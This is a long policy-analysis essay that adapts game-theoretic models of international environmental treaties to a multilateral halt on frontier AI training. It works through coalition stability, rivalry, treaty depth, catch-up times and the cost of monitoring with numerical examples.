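Which states would join and stay depends on how members and outsiders act once the coalition has formed. In the standard model, which *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) summarises, the members choose whatever is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. If a member leaves, the others stay together and choose what is best for the smaller group. They may do less than before, but they don't aim to punish the state that left.

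### Why the standard answer is three

The costs and benefits are those of Barrett's catastrophe model, with the catastrophe left out. Each unit cut is worth b to each of N identical states, and cutting q units costs a state cq²/2. A state acting alone cuts until the cost of the last unit, cq, equals its benefit, b, so it cuts b/c units. A coalition of n states counts the benefit to all n members, so each member cuts nb/c units.

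With b = c = 1, an outsider cuts 1 unit and each member cuts n. A member that leaves a coalition of n changes its payoff in three ways:

- It cuts 1 unit instead of n, which saves it (n² − 1)/2 in costs.
- It loses a benefit of n − 1 because of its own smaller cuts.
- It loses another n − 1 because each of the n − 1 remaining members cuts one unit less.

A member therefore gains by leaving when (n² − 1)/2 > 2(n − 1). Dividing both sides by (n − 1)/2 gives n + 1 > 4, so a member gains by leaving whenever the coalition has more than three members. Changing b or c multiplies both sides by the same factor, and N does not appear in the inequality, so the stable coalition has three members whether the world has five states or 190.

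The table gives the payoffs for ten states.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Without an agreement, each of the ten states gets 9.5, for a total of 95. If all ten cooperated, the total would be 500, a gain of 405. The coalition of three raises the total to 143, a gain of 48, which is about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. The seven states outside the coalition get 42 of that 48.

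Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, give the share for any number of states as 12(N − 2)/(N(N − 1)²), which is 45 per cent for five states and about 0.1 per cent for a hundred. The coalition stays the same size however many states there are, but it is worth far more when there are few. This favours AI, where few states matter.

The answer of three is also slightly fragile. A member of a three-state coalition gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, and the result assumes that an indifferent state joins. Any small drawback to membership, such as having to open data centres to inspectors, would make leaving the better choice and reduce the coalition to two.

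### Large coalitions that achieve little

The first of the two models in Barrett's 1994 paper makes the setting more realistic. Each further cut is worth less as total cuts grow, and members choose their cuts first, knowing how outsiders will respond. Larger coalitions can then be stable.

Suppose each of ten states gets b(Q − Q²/2)/10 from total cuts of Q, and cutting q still costs it cq²/2. The table compares cheap cuts with expensive ones. Gains are percentages of the states' total payoff without an agreement, and the values are illustrative.

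| c/b | Stable coalition | Gain if all ten cooperate | Gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 states | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 states | 25% | 5.6% |

In the first row, each of the six members cuts about 0.098. If one left, the other five would drop to 0.082 each, because they know outsiders will make up some of the difference. The state that left, now an outsider, would end up cutting 0.098 again. It would save nothing by leaving, so it stays. But when cuts are this cheap, states would make most of them without a treaty, cutting 0.91 in total compared with 0.99 under full cooperation.

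Barrett's pessimistic result is that a large coalition is stable only when it achieves little more than states would without an agreement. Only a few states join when cooperation would add a lot.

Later work corrected the details. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved the version in which members move first. They found that with more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four members, whose welfare is then almost as low as it can be. Alistair Ulph and Santiago Rubio (2006) found that larger coalitions could be stable. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, reconcile the two results. The limit of four holds as long as every state still emits something, and larger coalitions become stable when emissions reach zero. They reach Barrett's conclusion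 again in their own model, where states choose emissions and clean-up separately. Large coalitions form when clean-up is cheap, but each state would then do much the same alone.

Karp and Simon challenge an assumption behind the pessimism. They prove that, with benefits like those in the three-member example, no more than three states will join if the cost of each further unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. Economists had nearly always assumed that it does, but basic theory does not require it. If the cost rises steeply at first and then levels off, a coalition of any size can be stable. In the ten-state example, all ten would stay if the cost of a further unit rose only 1/64 as fast after the ninth unit as before it.

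An AI halt might have a cost curve like that. Most of the sacrifice could come from giving up the largest training runs, with limits on research adding little, or the reverse. Nobody has measured how the sacrifice divides between the two.

Differences between states do not obviously make stable coalitions larger. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, modelled countries that pollution harms to different degrees and found that stable coalitions were no larger than among identical countries. If the differences were strong enough, only one type of country joined. This is discouraging for a halt that has to include both worried and unworried governments.

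The evidence from outside the models is mixed. Karp and Simon report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation, but Osmani and Tol point out that the theory cannot explain treaties with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Trade is one possible explanation. Eichner and Pethig, in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, find that stable agreements may be significantly larger among countries that trade with each other.

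### When halting is a yes-or-no choice

Under a halt, a state either trains past the capability trigger or it doesn't, whereas it can cut its emissions by a little or a lot. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) begins with a game in which states have a similar binary choice, to act or not. Each state that acts loses c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of b. Since b is less than c, no state acts alone. A coalition of k states acts if kb is at least c, and the stable coalition has the smallest k for which this is true.

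Suppose that three states can train at the frontier, with b = 4 and c = 6. One state alone would get 4 − 6 = −2 by halting, so it races. Two states that halt get 8 − 6 = 2 each. The third state gets 8 without halting and would get only 12 − 6 = 6 by joining, so it stays outside, and the stable size is two.

Both members stay because each is pivotal, meaning that the halt ends if it leaves. If one left, the other would be better off racing than halting alone, so both would get 0 instead of the 2 each gets by staying. In a coalition of three, a member would leave, knowing that the other two would continue the halt.

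This works even though the two members face a prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, C = 2, R = 0 and S = −2). Being pivotal stops a member from leaving openly, but only detection and retaliation can deter secret training.

In the yes-or-no game, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, since a single state can't make a halt worthwhile on its own. And when only two of the three need to halt, each would prefer to be the one left out, because it would get 8 instead of 2. Kováč and Schmidt note that no country in this position wants a reputation for being cooperative, because the others would then expect it to join. The United States and China could hardly avoid that expectation, but a third or fourth AI power might stay out for this reason.

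Lowering the cost of halting can also reduce both participation and the total gain. With five states, b = 4 and c = 9, three states halt and the total gain is 33. If c falls to 7, two states are enough, so the third drops out and the total gain falls to 26. Karp and Simon also find that participation rises with the cost of taking part in a similar model. An assessor therefore can't assume that a technology which lowers the cost of complying will bring in more members.

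### The chance to negotiate again

In the standard game, states decide once whether to join. In Kováč and Schmidt's main model, states can suspend the talks and try again in the next period, which can sustain much larger coalitions.

Suppose five states with b = 4 and c = 6 all expect a halt with all five as members, which would give each of them 20 − 6 = 14 per period. If one refuses, the other four can halt without it and get 10 each, or they can get nothing for a period and then halt with all five. They prefer to wait if 14δ > 10, which requires a discount factor δ above 0.71. In that case, refusing only delays the halt, so the state may as well join at once. In the one-off game, the same numbers gave a coalition of two.

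Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2002), in *International Environmental Agreements*, reach a similar result in a different way. They find that stable agreements can be much larger if a state thinking of leaving considers how the others will react, and not just its own immediate gain.

Both results give governments a reason to say in advance that they will not settle for a partial halt. However, Kováč and Schmidt assume that an agreement lasts once states have signed it, although they argue that members would have no reason to dissolve it. A more serious problem for AI is that governments must be able to tolerate the delay while they wait for a full agreement. Another year of emissions makes the climate a little worse, but another year of racing might take somebody past the danger point. Four frightened governments might therefore prefer an incomplete halt now, and a hold-out that knew this could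 safely refuse to join.

### Adding rivalry

A state can get the benefits of a climate treaty, such as cleaner air, without joining. The same is true of an AI halt, but a state that stays out also gains AI capability relative to the members. Fudenberg and Koh include this relative gain in their model of two firms, where a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The yes-or-no game would have to include a similar effect to represent an AI halt.

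Let r be the rivalry term, the amount that each racing state gains at the expense of each halting state. If k of N states halt, a member gets kb − c − r(N − k) and a hold-out gets kb + rk. If everybody races, nobody gains on anybody, and all get 0. The members are willing to halt only if they get at least 0, which means that

k ≥ (c + rN)/(b + r).

The stable coalition is the smallest k that satisfies this. With b = 4 and c = 6 as before, the coalition grows as rivalry gets stronger.

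| Rivalry term (r) | Members needed, three capable states | Members needed, five capable states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 |

With three capable states and r = 1, the two members get 1 each instead of 2, and the hold-out gets 10 instead of 8. At r = 2 the members have nothing left to gain. At r = 3 they would get −1 by halting, so they go back to racing. In general, a single capable hold-out breaks a halt among all the others when

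r > (N − 1)b − c.

The right side is what each member would gain from the halt if there were no rivalry. A hold-out is therefore most dangerous to the halt when that gain is small. If fear of losing control raised b from 4 to 10, the two members could tolerate any r below 14.

Stronger rivalry leaves less room for a partial halt, but it gives every state more reason to join a complete one. At r = 3, the third state can no longer expect a free ride, because the other two will not halt without it. It gets 0 if it stays outside and 6 if it joins, so it joins. All three states are pivotal, so a halt by all of them is stable for the same reason that the pair was stable before.

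This depends on the hold-out believing that the others would walk away, which is easier to believe before they have halted than after. The hold-out must also prefer a halt by all three states to a race among them. If the third government sees little danger and values each state's restraint at 1 instead of 4, joining would give it 3 − 6 = −3. A race would give it 0, so the threat of a race would not persuade it to join. As with two states, one unworried government is enough to prevent the halt.

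The rivalry term counts one state's gain as another's loss, which probably overstates the rivalry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more when both advance equally. If a hold-out's progress also brought the members cheaper medicines or better software, r would be smaller.

### How fast a hold-out catches up

The rivalry term can change over time. A country well behind the frontier takes little from the members when they sign, but it keeps advancing during their halt.

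In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind a leader that has halted takes 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader takes only 4.4 months. The model's inputs are illustrative, and its leader is one country, not a coalition.

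If r is close to zero at the start and passes 2 when the hold-out catches up, the two-member halt in the example would last a year against the weaker follower and less than five months against the stronger one. It might end sooner, since members that see a hold-out catching up have little reason to wait until it does. An assessor should therefore consider where each outsider could be in a year or two as well as where it is now.

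### Which states an AI halt needs

For now, a halt seems to need few members. The United States and China are both necessary because they have the leading models. Neither could accept a halt that left the other racing, unless it feared losing control of AI so much that it would stop alone.

Chip production is concentrated too, although in different places. Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore matter to a halt even if neither would train a frontier model, because a country that wanted to catch up would probably need chips or equipment from them. China's own chip industry makes it less dependent on these suppliers than other potential hold-outs.

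A small coalition may be enough if it includes the states able to host frontier development. Finke thinks all of them would probably sign. If he is right, the remaining countries can stay outside without doing much damage, as long as they remain unable to train at the frontier.

However, the list of capable states is likely to grow. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any place with enough capacity to violate an agreement has to be under some form of control. They warn that dangerous capabilities may require less computing power over time, so more actors could violate the agreement and it would be harder to enforce. In the table above, going from three capable states to five raises the number of members needed from two to three when r = 1, and from three to four when r = 4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial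 Superintelligence* lists countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by members as the two main threats to it.

This analysis applies a theory of pollution to a case it was not built for. A search of recent preprints found no coalition model of an AI halt among many states, although one may exist elsewhere. Roussel and colleagues leave the case of more than two states to future work, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, based on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of racing teams. The rivalry calculation suggests the same for partial halts, but also that a complete halt could survive with several members if each was pivotal. A proper model would have to account for differences in states' capabilities and in how much danger they see, which the numbers here do only crudely.

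### Two agreements instead of one

The states that matter might not all sign the same treaty. The United States could lead one halt among its allies while China led another. Each agreement would then have to be stable by itself, and no member of either should want to switch to the other.

According to a column on VoxEU, Osmani and Tol tested whether a second environmental agreement helps. It barely does when there are many countries, because each agreement attracts only a small group and nearly all countries stay outside both. Two small groups can include most countries if there are only a few.

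In the three-member model with six states and b = c = 1, one coalition of three captures 32 per cent of the possible gain, and two capture 64 per cent. Switching coalitions would reduce a member's payoff from 13.5 to 12, so no member would switch. With 100 states, the second coalition raises the share only from about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

AI looks more like the case with six states, so separate American and Chinese agreements could in principle achieve much of what a single agreement would. But each bloc would halt only if it expected the other to halt too, so the blocs would be in the same position as two states. They would not need a common treaty, but each would still need evidence that the other had stopped, and inspectors who answer only to their own bloc would not provide it.

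## Deciding how strict the halt can be

Whether a state joins a halt and complies with it depends partly on how much it has to give up. The depth of an agreement is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans only training runs nobody was going to attempt has no depth, so every state can sign it and comply perfectly. A deeper halt reduces the danger more, but gives each member more to gain by cheating.

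### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, several international lawyers and political scientists had noticed that states usually comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Two of them, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, wrote that non-compliance is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance". In their view, states break treaties because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the means to keep their promises, or because social and economic conditions change. They recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They warn that punishing a minor breach can set off a long series of retaliations.

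Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that this may show only that most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to be broken.

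Nuclear arms control offers some support. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze land-based missile launchers in 1972, when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. It hardly restricted improvements to the missiles. SALT II required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides already planned.

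The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much deeper, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent over its announced size. Ambiguous wording explains some of the disputes but not these violations. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from acting on the others. Rivals could count one another's battleships more easily than they could check their weight.

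The INF Treaty and the START treaty on long-range weapons are exceptions, since both made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cuts were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. Their doubt is reasonable, but it also reveals a weakness in their measure of depth. Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a defender of their argument can explain away almost any deep agreement.

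A treaty can attract states that are already willing and still get them to do more than they otherwise would. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) makes this point in reply to a similar criticism, that states sign only what they already mean to do.

Oil tanker regulation may be the most useful case for an AI halt, because both schools cite it as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could check compliance with the new rule more easily, which fits the case for transparency. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about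 $20,000 a day. Fines for dumping were usually far smaller. An AI halt will probably need both clear rules and quick consultation to handle honest mistakes, and a penalty large enough to deter a government that wants to cheat.

### The limit on depth

Downs and colleagues illustrate their argument with two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff. The more they agree to cut, the more each gains by secretly keeping its tariff high, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, the threat of a two-period trade war can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

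A simpler version shows where such a limit comes from. Let q be the depth of a halt, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete stop). The halt is worth Bq to each state in every period, and a state that cheats gains an extra Gq² once, after which the others race for ever. Cheating then costs it Bq in every later period, which is worth δBq/(1 − δ) today. The halt holds when this loss is at least Gq², which means that

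q ≤ δB/((1 − δ)G).

For example, if B = 1 and G = 10, the deepest halt that holds is 0.4 at δ = 0.8 and 0.9 at δ = 0.9. A halt deeper than the limit fails completely. At δ = 0.8 and a depth of 0.5, a state that cheats gains 2.5 immediately and loses 2 later, so both states cheat and get less than they would have from a shallower halt that held.

The limit is lower if the race ends after a while and the halt resumes. The table gives the deepest halt that each length of punishment supports, with the same B and G.

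| Length of the race after a violation | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 periods | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 10 periods | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| For ever | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Slow detection also reduces how strict the halt can be. If the others need two periods to respond and the cheater collects its gain in both, the limit at δ = 0.9 falls from 0.90 to 0.43. Better inspection can therefore allow a stricter halt as well as make an existing one safer.

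The result depends on the squared term, which makes the gain from cheating small under a weak halt and large under a strict one. If the gain were Gq, q would cancel out of the condition, and the states could keep either a halt of any depth or none at all. Nobody has measured the gain for AI, but a squared one seems plausible, since a secret run just past a loose cap would bring a small advantage and the only large run in the world might bring an enormous one.

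Fear of losing control affects how strict a halt can be more than any treaty clause could. If it reduced G from 10 to 4, states with δ = 0.8 could sustain a complete halt. If it removed the incentive to cheat, the states would be in a coordination game, and a deep agreement would no longer require punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if dilemmas in which states gain by cheating are rare in practice. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than enforcement has, although governments don't know how to produce such changes on demand.

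### A wide, weak treaty or a narrow, strict one

Strict terms can also drive members away. In the standard pollution model, where members do what is best for them as a group, only three will stay. Looser terms might keep more members.

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett describes a "consensus treaty", in which every country with a stake takes part but each contributes too little, because nobody could credibly punish countries for breaking stricter terms. He thinks such a treaty can still be the better choice when sharing the work among more countries lowers its total cost, as with cutting emissions. In *Modesty May Pay!* (2008), Michael Finus and Stefan Maus make a related case for treaties whose members deliberately aim for less than their joint best.

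Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, represent looser terms by the weight that each member gives to the other members' welfare. A weight of 1 is full cooperation and 0 is pure self-interest. Their model runs over time, but the effect already appears if we put the same weight, w, into the three-member model. A member of a coalition of n then cuts 1 + w(n − 1) units instead of n, and the condition for staying becomes n ≤ 1 + 2/w. For ten states, this gives:

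| Weight on other members (w) | Stable coalition | Each member cuts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 states | 3 units | 12% |
| 0.5 | 5 states | 3 units | 20% |
| 0.25 | 9 states | 3 units | 36% |

Each member makes the same sacrifice in all three rows. Under full cooperation, nine members would each have to cut 9 units, and most would leave. The looser treaty requires only 3 units from each member, so all nine stay.

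Colombo and colleagues also find that loose agreements attract more members but end sooner, while strict ones are small and last longer. The loose agreements still produce more total welfare. This welfare result transfers poorly to AI, because the countries in their model add to a stock of public benefit that remains after the agreement ends. Restraint in AI training leaves less lasting benefit. Safety research done during a halt would survive it, but the danger would return as soon as the states resumed training.

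Downs and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that leaving out states that are likely to cheat might let the rest set and enforce stricter terms, although they admit they don't know whether states face this choice. An AI halt can't leave out the United States or China, so the choice arises only for other powers. With three capable states, all of them join in the pollution model even when w is 1, so looser terms gain nothing. With five, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 brings in the last two and raises the gain from 45 to 75 per cent of what is possible.

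However, these shares are based on the total restraint of all states, which is the right measure for pollution. If one reckless laboratory anywhere could cause the catastrophe, the total matters less than whether any state crosses the danger threshold. Loosening a cap to bring in a dangerous hold-out is then worthwhile, but only if the looser cap still keeps everyone below that threshold.

### What treaties have achieved

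The two main climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, seem directly comparable. Kyoto gave industrialised countries binding targets, while Paris set a common goal of limiting warming to two degrees and let each country choose its own contribution. Colombo and colleagues treat Kyoto as strict and Paris as loose.

Kyoto was strict mainly in form. Its targets averaged a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels, and Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, which they were already far below after their economies collapsed. The perfect compliance of the 36 countries that took part fully is therefore the kind of evidence that Downs and colleagues distrust. Paris attracted nearly every country, but high membership is easy to achieve when governments set their own targets. Colombo and colleagues cite the markets' reaction, including an 11 per cent fall in the shares of Peabody, a coal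 company, as a sign that Paris might still work. However, that reaction only shows what investors expected, and doesn't establish that emissions fell.

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the team. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect on average.

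In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, unlike procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes. The team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included plans to compare treaties by enforcement and by number of parties, so the team is less likely to have picked out a chance result.

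Smaller negotiations also did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken the terms until everyone can agree. This is encouraging for an AI halt, which needs few members.

The evidence has several limits for this purpose:

- Hoffman and colleagues counted only treaties among more than two countries. That excludes the two-party SALT agreements, and it would exclude a halt between the United States and China alone.
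- By enforcement they meant a penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. They did not test the threat that matters most here, which is that the other side will resume what it had stopped.
- Governments don't choose enforcement at random. Those that accept it may be the ones that already intend to comply.
- An average with no significant effect can hide individual treaties that worked. The authors themselves want more and better studies.

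Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, which neither school fully explains. One possible explanation is that a trading partner can always retaliate by closing its market, and an AI halt would rely on the same kind of retaliation.

*Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects from ratifying a treaty than from earlier stages, and none from its entry into force. The research team credits the process of negotiating, which may itself change how governments behave. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties after deciding to change course.

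### How an AI halt can be weaker than it looks

A halt can look strict and still have little depth. Suppose two states plan to use 100 units of computing on frontier training next year, and a treaty forbids the runs that account for 80 of them. If the treaty exempts defence, and defence accounts for half of those 80 units, the states give up only 40 units and the depth is 0.4 rather than 0.8. If developers can relabel another 20 units as safety research, the depth falls to 0.2.

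| Term | How it can leave plans unchanged | What would show that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing per training run | The cap is above every run that anyone has planned | A developer has to cancel or shrink a particular run |
| Capability trigger | No model will reach it while the agreement lasts | Independent forecasts put planned models past it |
| Exemption for research or defence | The same training continues under another name | The exempt projects are few, small and open to inspection |
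| Limits on computing but not on algorithms | Developers reach the forbidden capability with permitted runs | The cap falls as algorithms improve, or the treaty also restricts the research |

The last row has the same weakness as SALT, which limited the number of launchers but not the quality of the missiles. If developers halve the computing needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a fixed cap on computing allows a capability that would have taken eight times as much computing at the start.

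An exemption can be deliberate, though. In the earlier example, states with δ = 0.8 could keep a halt of depth 0.4 but would break one of depth 0.8, so the exemption might be what makes the agreement last. But besides permitting some training, it requires inspectors to tell exempt runs from forbidden ones. This slows detection, which lowers the limit on depth.

To judge whether a proposed halt would change what states do, an assessor must estimate what each state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation at signing or the trend before it. For AI the trend is better, since a cap at today's level would be a large concession if training runs were growing quickly. The estimate should draw on chip orders, power contracts and construction that predate the talks, because governments that expect a cap have a reason to announce huge projects and then offer to abandon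 them.

The trend can also mislead. After a frightening accident, developers might stop large training runs on their own, and a treaty requiring them to stop would look deep but change little. It could still matter later, once the fear had faded and only the treaty kept developers from starting again.

The penalties a government will accept are another clue. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders often deliberately keep trade penalties low because they foresee times when breaking the rules will suit them. A government that accepts a strict cap but resists every serious penalty may be planning for such a time.

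A conditional halt has no depth until AI reaches the trigger, however strict it becomes later, because members don't have to change what they do before then. Even years of perfect compliance before the trigger would be no evidence that members will stop once AI reaches it.

### Whether a shallow halt helps if the danger lies past a threshold

So far each extra bit of depth has been worth the same amount. But if AI becomes dangerous at a particular level, a halt too shallow to keep states below that level may be worth nothing. Suppose, again with G = 10 and δ = 0.8, that a halt is worth 1 per period if its depth is at least 0.6, which keeps every state below the dangerous level, and 0 otherwise. At a depth of 0.6, a state that cheats gains 3.6 and loses 4, so the halt holds. At 0.4, states would reach the dangerous level anyway. None of them would lose anything if the agreement ended, so even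 a small gain from cheating would break it.

In this case the stricter halt is more stable, because the full value of safety depends on it. The strictest halt the states could keep rises from 0.4 to about 0.63. If avoiding the danger required a stricter halt than that, the states could not keep one that worked.

Governments are unlikely to know the required depth. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a halt of depth 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance of being enough. Equal increases in depth then add equal benefit, and the limit on depth returns to 0.4. States that could have made themselves safe by agreeing to a known requirement of 0.6 have to settle for a 40 per cent chance of safety.

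A halt that is too weak to prevent the danger can still postpone it. If AI becomes dangerous at 64 times the computing used in today's largest training runs, and those runs grow fourfold each year, developers will reach that level in three years. Under a cap that lets runs only double each year, they will reach it in six, if algorithms stay the same. The extra years are valuable if researchers use them to make AI easier to control, but much less valuable if governments take the signed treaty as proof that the problem is solved.

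A shallow halt can also prepare for a deeper one. Inspectors could learn to check data centres, and governments could settle disputes over ambiguous runs, while nobody has much to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues agree that cooperation may begin with terms that need little enforcement, but they expect further progress to depend on handling much stronger temptations to cheat. A shallow halt meant as a first step should therefore start with the inspections and penalties that stricter terms will need, because members will accept them more readily before they have anything to hide.

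## Working out how long the halt can hold as capabilities grow

A halt that passes every test above when it begins can fail one a year later, even if nobody has cheated. Companies can keep building data centres during a halt because they still need chips to run existing models for customers. A state that breaks out in the second year therefore has more computing power than it would have had in the first, and the others have less time to respond. Gan calculates how quickly this could happen in a pause between a leading AI power and a follower. His inputs are illustrative, but the calculation shows what an assessor would need to find out.

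### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan's follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Its research depends on its computing power and on how much its AI models can help. Diffusion happens when the follower uses the leader's algorithms or uses distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap narrows.

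Suppose the follower is 100 points of capability behind and gains 16.7 points a month, the same speed as the leader, so it is six months behind. Its own research supplies 3.4 of those points, and diffusion, at 13.3 per cent of the gap, supplies the other 13.3. If the leader halts, the follower still has 31 points to go after six months, and diffusion now supplies only about 4 points a month. The last 31 points take another six months. In general,

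catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/k,

where k is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. In the example, k is 0.133 and u is 3.9, which gives 12 months.

Gan's full model also lets the follower's own research speed up as its chips and models improve. He fits it to estimates from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan attributes 81 per cent of early progress to diffusion because that share fits a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, but nobody has measured it. In the simpler version, a four-month lead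 with the same 12-month catch-up would raise the share to 94 per cent, and an eight-month lead would lower it to 58 per cent.

### How the window closes while the gap stays the same

While both sides keep the halt, neither side's best model improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power continues to double every six months. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret programme one year into the halt can therefore do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start.

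In the simple example, the follower's own research then supplies 6.8 points a month, and the follower catches up in about 8.2 months instead of 12. After two years, its research supplies 13.6 points a month, and catching up takes 5.1 months. Gan's full model gives 8.61 and 5.74 months for the same two cases.

Inspectors who compared only the two sides' best models would see no change over those two years. A fixed inspection standard would also become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret programme, they can catch a follower that breaks out at the start of the halt before it overtakes the leader, but not one that breaks out a year later.

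The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own training. Gan first sets this restart time to zero. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader is the one that cheats.

### How much monitoring the states need and will pay for

Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the halt at a given review date. The governments first decide whether to pay for monitoring, and then each either pauses or secretly advances. If monitoring reveals a secret programme within the response window, the other government chooses whether to restart. The cheating government cannot offer to stop, so the problem of renegotiation does not arise.

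Both governments have the same values. Survival is worth 1 to each, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which they expect to share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
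- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The threat to restart is credible because a government that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. If it restarts, it regains its half of strategic control, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. The extra development spending and danger subtract 0.8, so restarting leaves it 0.4 better off than waiting.

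A party that cheats gains 0.7 if monitoring misses its programme (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if monitoring finds it in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). Cheating has no expected gain once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. This is (T − C)/(T − R), the same fraction that gave the critical discount factor in the repeated game.

If monitoring would reveal a secret programme m times a month on average, the chance that it finds nothing in a window of w months is e^(−mw). To deter cheating, the states therefore need

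m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319, which means an average wait of 31 months for a discovery. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring costs each state ηm, and Gan sets η at 27. No state will pay more than it gains by halting instead of racing, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

The two limits meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the halt.

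| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Cost to each state | Value of the halt after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Monitoring could still deter cheating in month 24, but both governments would refuse to fund the halt because it would be worth 0.70 after costs, compared with 1.0 for a race.

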